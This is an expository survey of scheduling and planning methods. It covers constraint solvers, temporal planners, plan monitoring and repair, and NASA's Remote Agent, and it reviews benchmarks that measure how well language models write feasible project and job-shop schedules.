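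A solver given the constraint that A, C and D can't overlap reaches the same conclusion in one step, because together they take 9 hours and all three have to fit between hour 0 and hour 8. Extra no-overlap constraints can therefore save a lot of work.

### Branching and learning

With a limit of 12 hours, propagation removes some start times and then stops. C can still start at hour 3, 4 or 5, and D at hour 3 or 7. The solver then has to branch, which means splitting the problem into two cases and exploring one first. If it assumes that C starts by hour 4, then C must be running from hour 4 to 7, so D has to start at 7. That forces C to start at 3 and A at 0, which gives the 12-hour schedule from the first section. If a case fails, the solver backtracks and tries the other one.

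On larger problems, the order in which the solver tries cases matters a great deal. *Reinforcement Learning for Search Tree Size Minimization in Constraint Programming* (Heinz, Vilím and Hanzálek, 2025) studies failure-directed search, which deliberately looks for contradictions. After another part of the solver quickly finds good schedules, failure-directed search tries to prove that no shorter one exists. It does this fastest by choosing the splits that fail soonest, so it rates every possible split. A split's rating improves when one of its cases fails immediately or rules out start times for many other tasks. The search periodically restarts from the beginning but keeps the ratings.

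Heinz and colleagues noticed that choosing a split is like trying to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. The original method always took the split with the best rating, so it could overlook better ones it had hardly tried. Their version sometimes picks a different split. With this change and better settings, it ran about 2.5 times as fast as the original method in the same solver on project-scheduling problems.

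A solver can also learn from failures. Suppose the five tasks, with their three workers and 12-hour limit, are part of a much larger project. Among dozens of other decisions, the solver has assumed that B starts at hour 2 or later and that D starts after hour 5. D then has to start at hour 7 and C at hour 3, which would require B to start by hour 1, contradicting the first assumption. If the solver only backtracked, it could run into the same contradiction again after every change to an unrelated task. Instead, it traces the contradiction to just the assumptions about B and D and adds a constraint that either B starts by hour 1 or D starts by hour 5.

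This method, called lazy clause generation, relies on SAT solvers, which are programs that solve large problems made of true-or-false statements. It is called lazy because the scheduling solver translates facts such as "D starts by hour 5" into such statements only when it needs them. The statements can also be about order. Hebrard's *Disjunctive Scheduling in Tempo* describes a solver whose true-or-false statements stand for difference constraints, so each decision adds an arrow to a network like the ones above. Bit-Monnot treats the job shop in a similar way.

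### CP-SAT

CP-SAT, a free solver that Google develops as part of its OR-Tools software, combines these methods. Its core is a SAT solver with lazy clause generation and propagators for the no-overlap and cumulative constraints. The user specifies the tasks, precedence constraints and resource limits, and the solver handles the search, which makes it convenient for other programs to call, including language-model agents.

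CP-SAT adds a technique from integer programming, the other main exact approach. An integer program for the RCPSP typically has one yes-or-no variable for each task and each hour it might start. The solver first lets these variables take fractional values, so a task may start half at hour 2 and half at hour 5. This easier problem, the linear relaxation, gives a lower bound on the length of the shortest schedule, because allowing more schedules can't make the shortest one longer.

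CP-SAT also runs several different searches in parallel. Some look for better schedules, for example by keeping most of the current schedule and rearranging the rest, while others raise the lower bound. They share results, so a new best schedule gives the other searches a tighter limit. When the best schedule matches the lower bound, the solver reports that the schedule is optimal. If it runs out of time first, it reports the best schedule and the bound, so the user knows how far from optimal the schedule could be.

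### Planners that choose actions and times together

Unlike a scheduler, which receives its tasks in advance, a temporal planner also has to choose them. Amanda Coles, Andrew Coles, Maria Fox and Derek Long published POPF, one of the best-known temporal planners, in 2010. POPF splits each durative action into a start and an end, and builds a plan forwards from the initial state by adding one start or end at a time.

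For each unfinished plan, POPF keeps a simple temporal network of the action starts and ends so far. In the dark basement example, picking up the coin has to begin after the match is lit and finish before the match goes out. If the match burns for 5 time units and picking up the coin takes 6, the constraints form a negative cycle of length −1, and POPF discards the plan. When two actions don't affect each other, POPF leaves their order open so that they can overlap.

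OPTIC, a 2012 successor to POPF, keeps looking for better plans after finding one. It can also handle costs that depend on when something happens, such as a penalty for a late delivery.

Temporal Fast Downward, which Patrick Eyerich, Robert Mattmüller and Gabriele Röger published in 2009, keeps a clock instead. At each point it either starts an action or moves the clock to the next moment when something is due to happen. This keeps the search simple, but it can miss plans. Suppose opening a safe takes 8 time units and needs light only at the very end, and a match burns for 5. The plan must light the match between 3 and 8 units after starting on the safe. Nothing else happens in that interval, so the planner never tries lighting the match then. Cushing and colleagues proved in 2007 that planners which start actions only at such moments can fail whenever a problem requires actions to overlap.

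Temporal planners have difficulty with shared resources for another reason. POPF chooses which unfinished plan to extend by estimating how much work remains. The estimate comes from a simplified problem in which no action undoes anything, so a worker who starts a task remains available for others. At the start of the five-task project, the estimate is therefore the same for three workers as for thirty. The full search still checks the number of workers, but it finds conflicts one step at a time, whereas a cumulative constraint applies to all the tasks together.

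Temporal planners also seldom prove that a plan is optimal, partly because a proof would have to rule out every other set of actions as well as every other timing. When the tasks are known in advance and their durations are reliable, a scheduler is usually the better tool. Some planners use a scheduler internally. They limit the number of actions, let the scheduler choose which ones to include, and raise the limit if there is no solution.

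### Results on project scheduling

By 1992 an exact algorithm had solved all 110 projects in the standard collection, so Rainer Kolisch and Arno Sprecher generated harder ones with a program that controls how many precedence constraints a project has and how scarce its resources are. Their collection, PSPLIB, dates from 1996.

Heinz and colleagues ran their solver on every PSPLIB project that the literature still listed as open, with a limit of 15 minutes on a single processor core for each.

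| Tasks per project | Projects | Open before the test | Lower bound raised, still open | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 480 | 0 | – | – |
| 60 | 480 | 37 | 12 | 0 |
| 90 | 480 | 66 | 41 | 0 |
| 120 | 600 | 290 | 170 | 3 |

Most projects with 60 or 90 tasks therefore have proven optimal schedules, but almost half of those with 120 tasks do not. The number of projects still open, meaning those without a proven optimum, depends on which proofs a list includes. For projects with 60 tasks, Artigues's slides list 24 as open, while Heinz and colleagues list 37.

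Proofs for the harder projects can take hours. Laborie's *Results obtained with IBM CP Optimizer 12.9 automatic search* lists hard projects with 60 tasks that IBM's commercial solver finished on a laptop. They took an average of 13,822 seconds of processor time, or almost four hours. One took 935 seconds and another 31,541.

How hard a project is to schedule depends on more than its number of tasks. *Petri Net Induced Heuristic Search for Resource Constrained Scheduling* compares integer programming with A*, a search method that extends the most promising partial schedule according to lower bounds. Its version of A* solved more PSPLIB projects than the free integer programming solvers SCIP and CBC, and did so faster. Scarce resources slowed A* down most, while integer programming was hindered mainly by the size of the model.

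### Results on job shops

ScheduleOpt's *JSPLib* lists the best known schedule and lower bound for 332 job-shop instances. ScheduleOpt sells a commercial solver, OptalCP, so it has an interest in the results, but it publishes the data and encourages others to rerun the tests. In about May 2026, 100 of the instances had no proof of optimality. Some of these are quite small, while solvers can finish some very large instances in less than a minute.

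| Jobs × machines | Tasks | Status in JSPLib |
|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 225 | Ten of ten solved in under a minute |
| 20 × 15 (swv07) | 300 | Open, optimum between 1,541 and 1,594 |
| 1,000 × 10 | 10,000 | Ten of ten solved in under a minute |
| 100 × 100 (first of ten) | 10,000 | Open, optimum between 62,843 and 77,127 |
| 1,000 × 1,000 (first of ten) | 1,000,000 | Open, optimum between 549,392 and 877,062 |

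The ratio of jobs to machines explains much of this. With 1,000 jobs and 10 machines, the busiest machine nearly always has a job ready, so it can usually run without a break. The schedule then takes only as long as that machine's total workload, and no schedule can be shorter. When there are about as many jobs as machines, both jobs and machines have to wait, and simple lower bounds are much too low.

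ScheduleOpt also gave OptalCP and CP-SAT 10 minutes each on an ordinary four-core computer. OptalCP solved all ten instances with 15 jobs and 15 machines, nine of them in under 15 seconds, and CP-SAT solved nine. Neither solved any of the ten instances with 30 jobs and 20 machines. With 100 jobs and 20 machines, OptalCP took 11 to 31 seconds per instance. CP-SAT found the correct lower bound for all ten, but its schedules were 0.5 to 5.6 per cent longer than optimal.

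On the instances with a million tasks, CP-SAT's schedules were about 500 million time units long, compared with about 900,000 for OptalCP. The tasks last about 500 units on average, so CP-SAT's schedules took about as long as doing every task one after another.

Commercial solvers no longer hold all the records on the largest instances. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent write a special-purpose solver for one job shop with 100 jobs and 1,000 machines. It found a schedule 525,515 time units long, 0.6 per cent above the lower bound. The unchanged solver then improved the best known schedules for all ten instances of that size and solved two of them to proven optimality. On the same computer and with the same time budget, its schedules were at most 1.8 per cent above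 the lower bound, compared with 2.6 to 5.8 per cent for the commercial solver CP Optimizer and 2.4 to 4.4 per cent for Hexaly, also a commercial solver.

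## How classical systems handle surprises during execution

A solver's proof that a schedule is optimal holds only while the durations and capacities in its input are right. In practice, tasks overrun, machines break down and people fall ill. Many systems therefore use a separate program, the executive, to carry out the plan. According to Morris (2018), in *Dynamic Scheduling Under Uncertainty*, the executive turns the plan's abstract steps into concrete commands, issues them at the right times, monitors what happens and handles exceptions.

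### Noticing that a plan no longer works

The simplest way to monitor a plan is to check each action's preconditions just before starting it, but this can miss problems. In the household example, the goal is to be outside with the keys, and the plan is to get the keys, open the door and leave. Suppose the person opens the door and then puts the keys on a shelf. Leaving only requires an open door, so the check passes, and the person ends up outside without the keys.

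PLANEX1, the program that executed the STRIPS robot's plans, avoided this mistake. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes how it works out in advance which facts the rest of the plan depends on at each point. Fikes called each such set of facts a kernel model. PLANEX1 computes the kernels backwards, starting with the last, which contains just the goal. The kernel before any action contains that action's preconditions, plus every fact in the next kernel that the action doesn't bring about.

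| Point in the plan | Kernel |
|---|---|
| Before getting the keys | Inside |
| Before opening the door | Inside, has the keys |
| Before leaving | Inside, has the keys, door open |
| At the end | Outside, has the keys |

Before every step, PLANEX1 checks the kernels from last to first until it finds one whose facts are all true, then performs the action that follows it. With the keys on the shelf and the door open, only the first kernel holds, so the person picks up the keys. The kernel before leaving then holds, so the person leaves without opening the door again. The same search thus lets PLANEX1 repeat or skip steps as needed. If no kernel holds, PLANEX1 calls STRIPS to find a new plan that makes any one of the kernels true. Often one or two extra steps are enough to return to the original plan.

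Fikes traced through a scenario to show what the robot should do. It has to push three boxes together, but its description of the rooms leaves out an extra box, lists a closed door as open, and doesn't show that box 1 is already next to box 2. The robot bumps into the extra box, photographs it, adds it to the description and sets off for box 1 again. It finds nothing where box 1 should be and corrects the box's location. The description now shows boxes 1 and 2 together, so PLANEX1 skips the step of pushing them together. At the closed door no kernel holds, so STRIPS finds a way to fetch box 3 through another room. The robot then carries out the last step of the original plan.

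Checking a fact took a lot of computation because the robot's software had to prove it from the description, and the same fact often appears in several kernels. Fikes arranged the facts in a triangular table. The program tests each fact at most once per search, and when one is false, it skips all the kernels that contain it. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson called this a triangle table in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* and also used it to store plans for reuse. In *Triangle Tables* (1985), Nilsson proposed developing the idea into a robot programming language that allows concurrent actions.

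Some later planners record these dependencies as causal links. A causal link consists of a fact, the action that made it true and the later task that needs it. Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020), in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, used them in a program called SHOPFixer. When something unexpected makes a fact false, SHOPFixer looks up the first remaining task that needs it. If there is none, the plan continues unchanged. The method sometimes raises a false alarm. For example, a task may need somebody at a monitoring station where two employees are sitting. If the link records only one of them, the program treats the task as broken when that person leaves.

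Causal links and kernels concern facts that are true or false now, but a schedule with shared resources also depends on future capacity. At hour 3 of the five-task project, the 12-hour schedule needs two workers until hour 9 and one until hour 12, so an executive has to check any news about staffing against the number of workers needed at each hour through hour 12.

### Disturbing the five-task project

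Suppose it is hour 3, A and B have ended, and C is about to start. News arrives that only one worker will be available from hour 5 to hour 8. All three workers are present at hour 3, so an executive that checked only the current number would start C and have to abandon it two hours later. (As before, a task can't pause and resume.)

| Response | C | D | E | Project ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule, no longer feasible | 3–7 | 7–9 | 9–12 | 12 |
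| Keep the order and shift tasks later | 8–12 | 12–14 | 14–17 | 17 |
| Move D ahead of C | 8–12 | 3–5 | 12–15 | 15 |

Shifting keeps every decision about order and moves each task to the earliest time that now works. C needs two workers for four hours in a row, and they are first available for that long at hour 8. D waits for C even though D could have run in the meantime.

Repair changes part of the plan. Here, swapping C and D is enough, because D needs two workers for two hours and fits exactly between hours 3 and 5. Full replanning would give the three remaining tasks and the new staffing to a solver as a new problem. The resulting plan would also take 15 hours, because C cannot end before hour 12 and E takes another 3 hours.

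If the customer needs the project by hour 15, reordering meets the deadline but shifting does not. If the deadline is hour 14, no schedule meets it unless the problem changes. For example, the firm could borrow one worker from hour 5 to hour 7, so that C runs from 3 to 7 as planned, D from 8 to 10 and E from 10 to 13. An executive has to distinguish these situations, and a failed repair is not enough to do so, because a repair method can miss a schedule that exists. The argument about C and E does prove that no schedule meets the hour-14 deadline.

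The timing of the news matters too. If it comes at hour 4, C has already been running for an hour and D no longer fits before the workers leave. The earliest possible finish is then hour 17, two hours later than if the news had come at hour 3.

The choice of original schedule also matters. The order A, D, C takes 12 hours, the same as A, C, D. But with A, D, C, the team does D from hour 3 to hour 5 anyway, and simply shifting C and E later gives a 15-hour schedule, even if the news doesn't come until hour 5.

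### Repair and plan stability

With enough time, a solver that replans from scratch finds a schedule at least as good as any repair. Reasons to repair instead include speed and the arrangements people may have made based on the old plan. Goldman and colleagues add that large changes in response to small problems confuse users. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) used the title phrase for how much of the old plan survives. They compared replanning from scratch with a repair method based on a planner called LPG. Repair kept the new plan closer to the old one and could also produce it faster.

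Their measure of closeness, as Goldman and colleagues describe it, counts the actions that appear in only one of the two plans and ignores the order of actions. In the disturbed project, the 15-hour and 17-hour schedules contain the same five tasks as the original, so both would count as perfectly stable.

Comparing start times gives a different result. Shifting moves C, D and E by 5 hours each, 15 in total, while reordering moves them by 5, 4 and 3 hours, 12 in total. Reordering is the smaller change by this measure, but it also brings D forward by 4 hours without notice, and the materials for D may not have arrived. A delay rarely causes that problem. The right measure of stability depends on what people have already promised or prepared.

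Goldman and colleagues tested the 2006 findings more widely. The original LPG repair program could only handle changes before execution began, so they extended it to handle changes partway through. They ran 70 planning-competition problems about filling orders, driving planetary rovers and operating satellites, ten times each, with random disturbances such as failed shipments, lost samples or a loss of power. They compared plans with a measure based on data compression, in which two plans are close if a compression program can store both in little more space than one.

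Repair gave more stable plans than replanning with both LPG and SHOPFixer. SHOPFixer also repaired plans much faster than it replanned. LPG was clearly faster at repair only on the problems about filling orders. On most of the other problems, it took about 0.02 seconds either way, so repair could save little time. The researchers wrote the disturbances so that they never made a goal impossible, so the experiments don't show how either method behaves in a case like the 14-hour deadline.

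Researchers also disagree about what counts as a repair. SHOPFixer is a hierarchical planner, which uses recipes to break large tasks into smaller ones. Suppose the recipe for a delivery is to load a van, drive it and unload it, and the van breaks down after loading. SHOPFixer can abandon that recipe and start a different one. According to Goldman and colleagues, a 2018 method by Daniel Höller and others would reject this repair, because the method requires completed actions to be part of a valid recipe in the new plan. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) compares three hierarchical repair algorithms, each with its own definition of repair.

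Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that, in the worst case, repairing a classical plan is no easier than planning from scratch. An empty plan solves any problem whose goal is already true, so changing an empty plan to reach a new goal is the same as planning from scratch. They also showed that repair stays hard when the old and new goals differ in only one fact.

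Keeping as much of the old plan as possible can be harder than starting again. Nebel and Koehler found planning problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, but for which it is NP-complete to decide whether some new plan keeps at least a given number of the old steps. The requirement to keep old steps rules out most solutions, including the ones that are easy to find. Nebel and Koehler concluded that a program should insist on keeping as many steps as possible only when changing them would cause problems, as it may during execution, and not to save computing time.

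The 2006 experiments are consistent with this, because LPG's repair method doesn't guarantee the most stable plan and the test problems weren't worst cases. Repair is often quick because it starts from a plan that is mostly right.

Scheduling is similar. Shifting the remaining tasks is easy because their order stays fixed, but finding the best new order is another RCPSP. A repair method can limit the work by letting only tasks near the disturbance move. If it finds no feasible schedule, it can let more tasks move and try again. In the disturbed project, reconsidering C and D is enough.

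### Durations that nobody controls

Sometimes a scheduler knows in advance that a duration is uncertain. A simple temporal network can state that a test lasts between 2 and 5 hours, but the consistency check treats the duration as something the scheduler can choose. Vidal and Fargier (1997), in *Contingent durations in temporal CSPs*, extended these networks by marking the durations that the outside world determines. They replaced the consistency check with a check for controllability, which means that the scheduler can satisfy every constraint whatever those durations turn out to be.

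Controllability has three versions. A network is strongly controllable if one fixed timetable works for every possible outcome. It is dynamically controllable if some strategy works for every outcome using only what has happened so far. It is weakly controllable if every outcome has some timetable that works, which helps only if all the durations are known in advance.

For example, suppose a test starts at hour 0 and lasts between 2 and 5 hours. A report on it takes 1 uninterrupted hour to write. The report must be finished when the test ends or at most d hours later.

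| Value of d | Safe strategy | Controllability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | Write the report from hour 4 to hour 5 | Strong |
| From 1 to below 3 | Start writing when the test ends, or at hour 4 if it is still running | Dynamic |
| Below 1 | None | Weak |

A fixed timetable has to work whether the test takes 2 hours or 5. The report can't be finished before hour 5, in case the test takes 5 hours, or after hour 2 + d, in case it takes 2. A timetable can meet both limits only if d is at least 3.

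If d is smaller, the writer has to react. If the test ends before hour 4, the writer starts immediately and finishes 1 hour after the test ends. If the test is still running at hour 4, the writer starts then and finishes at hour 5, which is no earlier than the end of the test and less than an hour after it. This works whenever d is at least 1.

If d is less than 1, no strategy works for every possible test length. If the test lasts 2 hours, the report has to be finished before hour 3, so writing must begin before hour 2. But the test is still running then and may last until hour 5, which would mean the report is finished too early. The writer cannot yet tell which case applies. The network would still pass the ordinary consistency check, even with d = 0, because all its constraints hold if the test lasts exactly 2 hours and the report ends at the same time.

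The dynamic version is the most useful, but researchers at first didn't know how hard it was to check. A strategy has to cover infinitely many possible durations, and every decision can affect later ones. Morris, Muscettola and Vidal (2001), in *Dynamic Control of Plans with Temporal Uncertainty*, found that a program can nevertheless check it in polynomial time, and showed how to execute such networks efficiently.

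The guarantee holds only if the duration stays within the stated range. If the test is still running after 5 hours, the strategy no longer applies and the executive has to repair the plan. These networks also leave out limits on shared resources. As with an ordinary simple temporal network, the scheduler must first order the tasks that compete for a resource.

### Flexible schedules

A schedule can absorb some delays without repair if it stores the order of tasks instead of their start times. Researchers call this a partial-order schedule. For the order A, C, D, it contains the original precedence constraints and two new ones: A must finish before C starts, and C must finish before D starts. Only A and B can then overlap, and together they need exactly three workers, so no delay can cause a shortage of workers. If A takes 4 hours instead of 3, C starts at hour 4 and the project ends an hour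 later, with no need to recheck the number of workers.

The order of the tasks affects how much a delay lengthens the project. If B takes 5 hours instead of 2, the project still takes 12 hours in the order A, D, C, but 14 in the order A, C, D, because C has to wait for B.

A partial-order schedule protects against changes in duration, but not against a loss of capacity. Its constraints are sufficient only if there are three workers. When two of them are away from hour 5 to hour 8, C can't run then, wherever it is in the order.

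### Rolling horizons and dispatching rules

A scheduler can also deal with uncertainty by using a rolling horizon. It plans a limited period in detail, carries out the first part, and then plans again using the latest information. A factory might plan the next five days every morning and carry out only the first day of each plan. Each new plan is small and takes the previous day's delays into account.

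The planning horizon has to extend at least to the end of every task the scheduler is about to start. In the disturbed project, a two-hour horizon at hour 3 covers only a period with three workers, so the scheduler has no reason to delay C. Frequent replanning can also make plans unstable, since a job set for Thursday may move every morning. Schedulers often limit this by freezing the first part of the plan, but they then react more slowly to surprises in that period.

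Dispatching rules, which pick the next task whenever a worker or machine becomes free, don't need a plan. Besides "shortest first", common rules choose the task with the earliest deadline or the one with the longest chain of work after it. A rule always uses current information, and each decision takes very little computation. But a rule doesn't predict when the project will end, and it may choose badly because it ignores later consequences.

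In the five-task project, C and D are ready at hour 3, and there are enough workers for only one. "Shortest first" picks D, which happens to be the right choice if the workers leave at hour 5. "Longest chain first" picks C, because C and E together take 7 hours and D and E only 5. If nobody knows about the coming shortage, C fails at hour 5 and the project takes 17 hours. If the shortage is already known and the rule considers only tasks that will have enough workers for their whole duration, it skips C and starts D, and the project takes the optimal 15 hours without any search.

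Under a dispatching rule, speeding up one task can also make the whole project finish later. In the previous section's example, a machine starts a 5-hour task because the urgent 1-hour task won't arrive for another hour, and the project takes 16 hours. If an earlier job keeps the machine busy for that hour, both tasks are waiting when it finishes, "shortest first" picks the short one, and the project takes 12 hours. Finishing the earlier job an hour sooner would therefore lengthen the project by four hours.

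### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, a program called Remote Agent planned and controlled the activities of Deep Space 1, a NASA spacecraft. Operators normally send a spacecraft detailed commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals, such as staying on the desired trajectory. Remote Agent had a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a program that diagnosed faults. The planner produced flexible plans based on simple temporal networks, so the executive could adjust start times as events unfolded.

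*Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, a press release from JPL, the NASA laboratory that operated the spacecraft, describes how Remote Agent was to respond to a fault. The executive would first work with the diagnosis program to find a quick fix, such as turning an unresponsive camera off and on again. If that failed, it would ask the planner for a new plan that still achieved the mission's goals. If the problem was too serious, it would wait for help from Earth.

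The team simulated four failures during the experiment. JPL's *Futuristic Software Demonstrated on Deep Space 1 Wins NASA Award* reports that in one of them the camera appeared to be stuck on. A camera that stays on keeps using power that other activities need, so Remote Agent made and carried out a new plan that took the lost power into account.

Remote Agent itself had an unplanned failure. Engineers first noticed it when the program didn't shut down the ion engine as expected. SpaceDaily reported that parts of the software were still running, but the component that issued commands had stopped. The spacecraft was safe. After studying its data, the ground team ended the run on the Tuesday afternoon, a little over 29 hours after it began. By then Remote Agent had met about 70 per cent of its test objectives.

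The cause was a timing error in the exchange of information between two parts of the program. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, about 3,000 earlier runs on the ground had not revealed it. Remote Agent helped with the diagnosis by listing possible causes. The engineers judged it safe to continue without fixing the bug first and asked Remote Agent for a new plan. It flew the spacecraft for another six hours that Friday, completing all the objectives.

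Remote Agent could detect and work around a fault in the camera, but a fault in its executive disabled the component that had to respond to faults. People on the ground noticed the problem because the engine kept running after it should have stopped.

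## Language models asked to write a schedule directly

The simplest way to get a schedule from a language model is direct generation, in which the prompt contains the whole problem and the model writes the start times without a solver, code or other tools. A separate program then checks the answer against every constraint, so researchers can score it exactly. These tests measure how reliably a model can work out a schedule in its own text, which agents often do on a small scale when deciding what to do next. Factory scheduling doesn't need this method, because the CP-SAT solver is free.

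### The first tests

The early tests barely covered shared resources. PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, uses classical planning problems. NATURAL PLAN, from 2024, uses problems in everyday language about planning trips and scheduling meetings and calendar appointments. GPT-4 and other models of the time failed most of the problems in both.

AsyncHow, also from 2024, is closer to scheduling. Each problem lists the steps of an ordinary activity, how long each step takes and which steps must wait for others. The model must find the shortest total time if any number of steps can run at once. For the five-task project from the first section, the answer would be 9 hours, because there is no limit on workers.

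Among later tests, TCP (2025) adds time zones and changing periods of unavailability, and NLCO (2026) covers a broad range of optimisation problems described in words. Sharma and Sharma (2026) point out in *SCHEDBench* that the planning tests from PlanBench to TCP mostly leave out what makes scheduling hard, such as several jobs competing for one machine.

### Adding constraints one at a time

*R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025) tests how many constraints a model can handle before its schedules become unreliable. Its instances are RCPSPs in which any feasible schedule counts as a solution, however long it is. In the first phase, only precedence constraints apply, so any task order that respects them solves the instance. A generator sorts the tasks into two to five layers and adds constraints from earlier layers to later ones. There are 200 levels, and an instance at level 150 has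 150 precedence constraints.

In the second phase, the generator uses five layers and adds three more kinds of constraint:

- periods when a resource is unavailable
- earliest start times and deadlines
- pairs of tasks that may not overlap

Each kind of constraint applies with a probability of 75 per cent. CP-SAT checks every instance, and the generator replaces any that has no feasible schedule. Another version uses the same kinds of constraint to schedule moving server racks from one data centre to another. Each rack goes through shutdown, unracking, transport, installation and testing, and the racks share staff, a forklift and a convoy of vehicles.

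Each level has ten instances in each set. If F(k) is the share of feasible schedules at level k, a model's score is a weighted average over the 200 levels:

Σ k·F(k) / Σ k

A failure at level 200 therefore lowers the score 200 times as much as one at level 1, and a score of 1 means every schedule was feasible. The test covered nine models, each answering in a single reply, and the table shows six of them.

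| Model | Precedence only | All constraint types | Data-centre version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.971 | 0.924 | 0.661 |
| o3 | 0.933 | 0.931 | 0.214 |
| Grok 4 | 0.975 | 0.183 | 0.483 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.919 | 0.289 | 0.282 |
| o4-mini | 0.732 | 0.259 | 0.028 |
| GPT-4o | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.000 |

Models improved quickly on precedence constraints alone. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o produced feasible schedules for 8.8 per cent of the instances, and GPT-5, from August 2025, did so for 97.9 per cent.

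Jain and Wetter's conclusion that feasibility collapses once different kinds of constraint interact holds for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not for o3 and GPT-5. On the precedence-only instances with the same five layers, o3 scored 0.886, lower than its 0.931 with every constraint type included. Both o3 and GPT-5 produced at least seven feasible schedules out of ten at each of the 200 levels.

A sample prompt in the paper suggests one reason. It has 12 tasks, and 49 of the 66 possible pairs are not allowed to overlap, so most of the work has to run one task at a time. All 12 tasks can run one after another and still meet every deadline. Running them this way in a valid order satisfies the precedence constraints, the exclusions and the resource capacities, leaving only the time windows and the downtime to check. The exclusions make this easy solution more obvious, even though they look like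 an extra difficulty. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently didn't use it, since almost half of their errors were overlaps between tasks that had to stay apart.

The data-centre version was harder for o3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 first fell below seven in ten at level 95, and o3 at level 49. Even the sample prompt, at the lowest level with only two racks, is tricky. Moving rack 1 takes the convoy 33 minutes, and moving rack 2 takes 58. The convoy is unavailable from minute 41 to 88 and again from 169 to 203. Neither rack can be ready by minute 41, so both are waiting at minute 88. The two trips take 91 minutes in total, but the next interruption comes after 81, so one rack has to wait until minute 203.

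Under "shortest first", rack 1 would go first. Rack 2 would then travel from minute 203 to 261, and its 41-minute installation would end at minute 302, two minutes after its deadline. Rack 2 therefore has to go first. If the model picks rack 1 instead, the violation appears only at the end of rack 2's installation.

The synthetic prompt requires only a feasible schedule, while the data-centre prompt also tells the model to minimise total downtime. This goal does not affect the score, but it may lead a model to overlap tasks that it could safely run one at a time. A realistic story does not make the problem harder for every model, since Grok 4 scored much higher on the data-centre version than on the synthetic one.

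Precedence violations made up 93.7 per cent of the errors in o3's invalid schedules. Precedence was the simplest rule in the test, and o3 usually followed it when there were no other rules.

### Standard instances in everyday language

Sharma and Sharma built SCHEDBench from the collections that operations researchers use to test their solvers. Of its 1,132 instances, 262 are job shops from JSPLib, 700 are projects from PSPLIB, and 170 are nurse rosters and university timetables.

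A program turns each instance into English from templates and can vary the names, the phrasing and the order of the constraints. For example, a job shop with 10 jobs and 5 machines becomes a film production in which Scene Franklin needs the North Sound Stage for 12 hours and then the Second Unit Screening Room for 94 hours. Two annotators compared 100 of the texts with the original data and found no errors in meaning.

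Thirteen models each wrote one schedule per instance. The newest was an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5, so the results are weak evidence about later models. GPT-5.5 produced feasible schedules for 55.9 per cent of the instances, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview with 29.5 per cent. The average was 15.2 per cent. The table excludes the rosters and timetables.

| Instances | Number | GPT-5.5, % feasible | Average of 13 models, % feasible |
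|---|---|---|---|
| Job shops | 262 | 98 | 14.5 |
| Projects, one mode, 30 tasks | 100 | 57 | 10.9 |
| Projects, one mode, 60 tasks | 100 | 23 | 2.6 |
| Projects, one mode, 90 or 120 tasks | 200 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Projects, several modes, 10 tasks | 100 | 82 | 33.0 |
| Projects, several modes, 20 tasks | 100 | 57 | 13.6 |
| Projects, several modes, 30 tasks | 100 | 31 | 5.8 |

Overall averages overstate how well the weaker models schedule. Of GPT-5.4's 42 feasible answers, 39 were nurse rosters from a collection in which nearly every model solved the easy instances. Seven of the thirteen models didn't solve any job-shop problems.

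### Bookkeeping or search

Some of these instances are very hard for solvers, but only because solvers look for the shortest schedule. Running the tasks one at a time is always feasible in a job shop or a single-mode project, so a model can pass the feasibility check without any search. GPT-5.5 still failed that check on 96 per cent of the largest single-mode projects.

The likely explanation is that the model was trying to do better than the easy solution. The prompt asks for the shortest schedule, so a model has reason to overlap tasks and must then track what is running. This is fairly simple in a job shop, where a step can start once the job's previous step and the machine's previous task have both ended. The model needs to remember only one time for each job and one for each machine. In a PSPLIB project, the tasks share four resources, and the model must track the total demand on each.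 This difference fits GPT-5.5's results, which were close to perfect on job shops and poor on projects.

Even in a job shop, writing a good schedule requires tracking more information than writing a feasible one. Suppose the model schedules Scene Franklin first, without breaks. Franklin's five steps end at hour 296, and the scene uses the Stage A Screening Room only from hour 289. The next scene, Carlton, begins with 19 hours in that room. Carlton could start at hour 0, but a model that tracks only when the room was last in use will start it at hour 296, because finding the earlier gap requires the whole timetable.

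The scoring also lowers results on long schedules, because one mistake makes the whole answer infeasible. A model that places 97 tasks out of 100 correctly can still fail almost every large project. Suppose GPT-5.5 had the same chance of a mistake on every task, independently of the others. Its score of 57 per cent on 30-task projects would then imply a mistake on about one task in 54. At that rate it would get about 32 per cent of the 60-task projects right, and about 15 per cent of the largest ones. It actually got 23 and 4 per cent, so mistakes also became more frequent as the projects grew.

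R-ConstraintBench offers some indirect support for this explanation. Its synthetic prompt asks only for a feasible schedule, and GPT-5, which is older than GPT-5.5, still succeeded on instances with up to 200 precedence constraints. The comparison is loose because the two tests use different instances and settings. A direct test would give models the PSPLIB projects twice, asking once for the shortest schedule and once for any feasible one.

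### The order of the constraints

Sharma and Sharma designed SCHEDBench mainly to find out whether a model's performance depends on the problem's wording. They gave the models 470 of the instances in a plain version, with the original names and order, and again with new names, new phrasing and shuffled constraints, keeping the mathematical problem the same. The average share of feasible answers fell from 26.1 to 21.5 per cent. For GPT-5.5 it fell from 84.0 to 61.5 per cent, and almost all the loss was in projects.

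| Instances | Plain version, % feasible | Reworded and shuffled, % feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Job shops | 98 | 98 |
| Projects, several modes | 89 | 53 |
| Projects, one mode | 82 | 20 |

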